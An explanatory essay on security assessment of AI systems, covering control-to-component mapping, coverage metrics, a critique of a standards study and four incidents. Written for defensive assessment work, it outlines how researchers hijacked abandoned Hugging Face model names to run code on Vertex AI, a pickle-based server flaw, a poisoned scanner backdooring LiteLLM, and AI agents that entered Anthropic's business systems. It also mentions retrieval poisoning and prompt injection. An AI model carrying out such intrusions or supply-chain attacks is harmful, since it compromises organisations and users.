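| Question | Gap if the answer is no | Example from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the inventory list the component? | Missing component | The plan omits the chat application's conversation logs |
| Does any control address the threat? | No control | Every technician can edit the maintenance records, so any of them could add false entries |
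| Does the plan state where the control operates? | No location | "Event logging: implemented" |
| Is that the right place? | Wrong component | Database permissions protect the injury reports, but the fine-tuned weights may have memorised them |
| Does somebody own the control? | No owner | The engineer who maintained the hash check on the weights has left |
| Is there evidence that it works? | No evidence | Nobody has tested the limits on queries |
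| Does the evidence apply to the current version? | Outdated record | The team tested the input filter with an earlier base model |

If an entry doesn't say where a control applies, the fault may be only in the paperwork. Logging, for example, might already run on every server, and an engineer could complete the entry in ten minutes by naming them. A control on the wrong component is harder to notice because the control itself works, so a test of database permissions, for example, would pass.

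A control without evidence may still work well, so the first step is to test it. If there is no control, somebody has to build one. If the plan omits a component, the assessor has to look for it in other sources, such as a bill of materials or interviews with engineers.

A record can become outdated without anybody making a mistake. The input filter may have stopped every test attack on the old base model, but a phrase that had no effect on that model might work on its replacement. Changes to the data can also make a record outdated. For example, a script that removes technicians' names from one column of the maintenance records will miss any names in a free-text field that the records team adds later.

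### Ten controls and twelve threats

In an invented example, the manufacturer's plan contains ten controls, all marked "implemented", so a progress report would show 100%. Seven of them each operate on a particular component. The plan records the other three (staff training, an incident response plan and event logging) only for the whole system. The security team then lists the twelve pairs of component and threat that it considers relevant and scores the risk of each from 1 to 10.

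| Component | Threat | Control located there | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Tampering before download | Signature check | 5 |
| Maintenance records | Unauthorised reading | Database permissions | 4 |
| Maintenance records | Poisoning | None | 10 |
| Fine-tuned weights | Theft from storage | Encryption | 3 |
| Fine-tuned weights | Alteration in storage | Hash check at loading | 4 |
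| Fine-tuned weights | Disclosure of memorised injury reports | None | 9 |
| Retrieval index | Hidden instructions in a manual | None | 8 |
| Chat application | Prompt injection typed by a user | Input filter | 3 |
| Chat application | Denial of service | Query limits | 1 |
| Conversation logs | Unauthorised reading | None | 6 |
| GPU servers | Break-in over the network | Firewall | 4 |
| GPU servers | Memory faults | None | 3 |

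Seven of the twelve pairs have a control located there, so coverage is 7/12, or 58%. The five missing pairs are:

- **Maintenance records and poisoning:** the permissions limit who can read the injury reports, but every technician can edit the records.
- **Fine-tuned weights and memorised injury reports:** the permissions apply only to the database.
- **Retrieval index and hidden instructions:** the input filter checks what technicians type and ignores the passages that the software retrieves.
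- **Conversation logs and unauthorised reading:** nobody put the logs on the original component list.
- **GPU servers and memory faults:** neither the manufacturer nor the cloud provider has checked whether error correction is on.

The 100% figure is the share of chosen controls that somebody installed, and the 58% figure is the share of listed threats that have a control in the right place. The second is more useful to an authorising official, but it can also mislead because it counts every pair equally. Let xᵢ be 1 if pair i has a control and 0 if it does not, and let rᵢ be its risk score. Then

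coverage = Σxᵢ / n = 7/12 = 58%

risk-weighted coverage = Σrᵢxᵢ / Σrᵢ = 24/60 = 40%

Weighting also affects which control the manufacturer should add next. A control for either memory faults or poisoned records would raise the simple figure to 67%. The weighted figure would rise to 45% with a control for memory faults and to 57% with one for poisoned records, which is a reason to start with the records.

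The weighted figure is an average, so it does not show how exposed the weakest pair is, and an attacker can choose that pair. It also depends on scores that another team might set differently, and it does not show how much protection each pair has. For example, Google lists five controls against data poisoning but only one against model evasion (adversarial training and testing), not counting its general governance and assurance controls. Both threats would count as covered, but the failure of one control would matter more for evasion.

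An incomplete inventory can inflate coverage. If the team had overlooked the conversation logs, it would have counted eleven pairs and reported 7/11, or 64%. Stricter criteria reduce coverage to 33%, because only four pairs have a control that is located at the component, has an owner and is supported by current evidence. The hash check has no owner, nobody has tested the query limits, and the evidence for the input filter predates the current model.

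### A study of gaps in AI standards

A company that follows a general AI framework may still have such gaps. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 call for risk assessment without prescribing a method. It adds that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks a mature set of controls mapped to specific AI threats.

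Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They looked for "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They gave each concern a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the concerns, each of which stayed on the list only if at least three experts accepted it.

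The researchers found 136 concerns and assigned each to one of four causes. The largest group, 60 concerns, came from under-defined processes, where the document omits instructions an organisation would need. Another 33 came from ambiguous specifications, such as NIST's undefined phrase "acceptable limits". The ICO toolkit suggests mapping how data flows through a system but does not require it. A manufacturer that skipped this step might never notice that its conversation logs are used in the next round of fine-tuning.

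These examples are more useful than the paper's headline scores. The best known score is the "compliance-security gap", which Madhavan and colleagues describe as the share of high-risk concerns that remain unaddressed, but their formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. Scores calculated from the paper's own counts differ from the published ones.

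| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share calculated from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The published percentages would require 54, 21 and 24 serious concerns. The paper's discussion gives a third figure for NIST, 56%. The recalculated shares are almost identical across the three documents, so they don't support the conclusion that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap.

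The score is the share of the researchers' objections that they considered serious, so even with correct arithmetic it would not measure what its name suggests. A standard whose only flaw was serious would score 100%, worse than one with 49 serious flaws among 78.

Another score, the average share of a document's total risk that comes from each cause, has a similar fault. Each document's shares must add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI's concerns have three causes and those of the other two documents have four, so the averages are 0.33 and 0.25. The paper treats ALTAI's higher average as a weakness, but the difference comes entirely from the number of causes.

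The researchers agreed closely on which passages to flag, with reliability scores of 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1. This is good evidence that the passages are unclear, but the study did not test whether organisations that followed them suffered more attacks. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* also acknowledges that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never meant to be security standards, and its findings are a reason not to use them that way.

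### Four incidents

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how such gaps arise. Matching each case to a type of gap takes some inference, because the public accounts describe the failures but seldom include the organisations' security plans.

**Reused model names (wrong component).** Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, identifies each model by its author's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that after an author deleted their account, anyone could register that author's name again. They looked for models that Google's Vertex AI still offered with a green check mark after the author's account was gone. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the environment running the model. The same method worked on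 Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

This was a demonstration, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. Google's check mark meant that Google had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI. Customers who took the mark as proof of origin were relying on a check of the catalogue entry, but they needed a check of the files. Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. In some, the original author had transferred the model to a new owner, and the projects kept working because Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address. Their users therefore had no warning that an attacker could take over the old name.

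Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025. The manufacturer can protect itself by specifying the exact version of its base model or keeping a checked copy in its own storage.

**Copied server code (missing component).** Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw in several inference servers, the programs that run models and return their answers. These servers accepted data over the network without checking who had sent it, then processed it with pickle, a Python tool that can execute code hidden in the data. An attacker who could reach such a server could therefore run code on it.

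Oligo Security first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack, and later in software from NVIDIA and Modular and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Meta fixed its software in October 2024, and vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular fixed theirs in May and June 2025. At the time of the report, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

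The connection to inventories is an inference. A typical bill of materials lists packages, so it would leave out a file that someone copied by hand. If the manufacturer ran SGLang, its inventory would probably not list vLLM, so a security notice about vLLM would not produce an alert.

**The LiteLLM compromise (no control).** LiteLLM is a Python package that lets developers use many language models through one interface. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts its downloads at about 3.4 million a day. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that stole passwords and keys and installed a backdoor. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and the Python package library quarantined LiteLLM about three hours later.

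The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran whenever they built the package. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the developers had not pinned the scanner to a specific version, so their system ran a compromised release, which stole the credential for publishing LiteLLM. The security scanner was itself a component with access to that credential, but no control covered which version of it ran.

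Accounts differ in how firmly they state this cause. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) calls the Trivy compromise the root cause, while *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) calls it the likely cause. LiteLLM's developers wrote only that they "believe" the compromise came from Trivy, in a statement quoted in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from METU, a Turkish university. They also reported that customers using the official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were unaffected. The image's fixed dependency versions, a control missing from the scanner, protected those customers.

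**The intrusion at Anthropic (no owner).** In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) identifies these as sales, human resources and IT systems. According to a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then got in through other companies' business software and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models.

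Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had limited access but said they did not reach model weights, its AI systems' code or customers' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings are and whether Cathedral followed Anthropic's bug bounty rules.

A commitment to protect weights could have held throughout this incident while salary records leaked. The chats may also have contained design knowledge that such a commitment does not cover. According to 凤凰网, Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and criticised how Anthropic managed its outside software suppliers. His criticism suggests that nobody fully owned the connections between the suppliers' software and Anthropic's systems, although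 a weak control with a diligent owner could have had the same result.

The Record describes a clearer failure to settle responsibility. It reports that, according to Anthropic, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left test machines open to the internet and led to three incidents during model testing.

### The argument for mapping by component

The case for tying controls to components can be written as five premises and a conclusion.

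1. An attack acts on particular components.
2. A control reduces an attack only through the components on which it operates.
3. A control can operate on one component and be absent from another.
4. Readers have to judge the protection of each component from the documents.
5. A general statement about the whole system does not identify the components on which a control operates.

Readers cannot tell from a general statement about a control whether a given component has the protection it needs. They need a record that ties the control to the component.

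The statement "We encrypt stored data" is true if encryption is in place for at least one component. A reader usually wants to know whether it is in place for every component that needs it. The first claim does not imply the second, but the same wording can express either.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because in all four incidents the attackers or researchers had to reach something specific, such as a model name, a network port or a publishing credential.

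A control can protect one component while operating on another. For example, a manufacturer could limit the harm from a backdoor in its model's weights by checking the chat application's answers. If a mapping recorded only the component at risk, engineers would be unsure what to configure, so a mapping should record both that component and the one the control operates on.

Modern AI systems strongly support the third premise. The manufacturer treats its retrieval index as one component, but CoSAI divides a retrieval system into four: the model that converts text to numbers, the database that stores the results, the search algorithm, and the software that assembles passages for the prompt. An attacker could tamper with any of them. Strict database permissions would not help if someone had altered the conversion model to retrieve the wrong manual for certain questions. CoSAI also notes that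 different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, which makes uneven protection more likely.

The fourth premise is true of customers and most officials, but less so of the manufacturer's own engineers, who can log in to a server and check. The engineers benefit less from a written mapping, although it becomes more useful to them when one of them leaves.

A supplier could challenge the fifth premise with a general statement that identifies components, such as "we encrypt every stored copy of the weights, the training data and the logs". But to check it, an assessor would need a list of every copy and the evidence for each, which amounts to a mapping.

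The conclusion is about what readers can know. Showing that organisations should map controls to components also requires evidence that the work is worth the cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives some support. It argues that security standards must establish which components need protection, what threatens them and what counts as adequate protection for each, and it ranks creating such standards seventh for cost-effectiveness among its proposals. The incidents are weaker support, because the missing entry is easy to identify after an attack, and a mapping would have prevented them only if somebody had read it and acted on it.

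### Do organisation-wide controls already cover everything?

Some controls don't seem to need to be tied to a component. Google assigns most of the controls in SAIF to specific risks but applies its governance and assurance controls "universally to all risks and every stage" of development. Eight of the 24 controls are in this group, including red teaming, threat detection, incident response and staff education. Google makes a partial exception for policies and education aimed at users, saying their relevance "will vary".

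There is a serious case for not tying controls to components, because a company with good habits may protect components that nobody thought to list. Schneier, in *On AI Security*, recommends a report that traces how software security developed over 30 years. Engineers began by attacking finished programs, then analysed code and designs, and eventually adopted standards for the whole development process.

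The universal controls are worth having, but most of them apply to particular parts of a system. A red team attacks particular systems, and threat detection depends on logs from particular machines. If the manufacturer's red team tested only the chat window, the entry "red teaming: implemented" would be true even though the conversation logs were untested. An incident response team could not find out who uploaded a malicious manual if the retrieval index kept no record of uploads.

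Staff training and written policies apply to people across the organisation, so the manufacturer can reasonably record them for the system as a whole. But it should not use them to fill the five empty cells in its table, since training technicians about security does not stop the weights from revealing an injury report.

### Cost and outdated records

Mapping controls to components takes time, and lack of time is the main reason errors and missing information are common in software documentation, according to a 2020 survey of 146 practitioners cited by Appel. Effort is also one reason developers do not adopt the existing formats for documenting models.

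If each of the manufacturer's twelve entries took an hour to write and half an hour to review in each of the next three quarters, the work would take 30 hours in the first year. That is manageable for one application, but a company with 200 applications would need to share entries for common services and start with the highest risks.

Software can do part of the work, but Appel warns that fully automated documentation often contains errors and biases. Appel prefers interactive tools that help the author, but considers low-quality documentation better than none. For a security mapping, that holds only if readers know which entries nobody has checked. Otherwise, an official could trust a wrong entry stated as fact and accept a risk they would have noticed if the cell had been empty.

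Models and data change often, so some entries will become outdated. The manufacturer can detect this by recording the hash of the weights and the version of the dataset that each test used. When an engineer deploys a new model, software can compare the hashes and mark the old evidence as outdated, so the manufacturer knows to repeat the test.

General statements need fewer updates because they contain less information. "We encrypt stored data" remains true even if new models and forgotten backups are unencrypted, as long as one disk is still encrypted.

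### Tables that invite box-ticking

Empty cells in a table put pressure on its author to fill them. An employee with a deadline might complete the table by copying control codes from a published framework, including SAFE-AI's single control for model poisoning, without changing the system. Madhavan and colleagues argue more generally that organisations that concentrate on complying with standards can gain a false sense of security.

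The danger is greater if managers reward a higher coverage percentage. The manufacturer's staff could split the chat application's input filter entry into three, for the web page, the phone app and the voice interface. Coverage would rise from 7/12 to 9/14, or 64%, with no new protection. They could reach the same figure by deleting the conversation logs from the list. The percentage is therefore a poor target, and the names of the uncovered pairs should always appear beside it.

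The manufacturer had already ticked all ten controls in a plan that didn't list components, so leaving components out does not prevent false ticks. A table of controls and components makes a false tick easier to expose, because an assessor can choose one cell and test it.

The manufacturer can reduce the temptation by accepting "none" and "unknown" as complete answers and by asking for a test result instead of a tick. It could also have someone outside the platform team pick three covered pairs each quarter and try to defeat the controls. If a control failed, the team would change the cell to "none" until it had fixed the fault and repeated the test.
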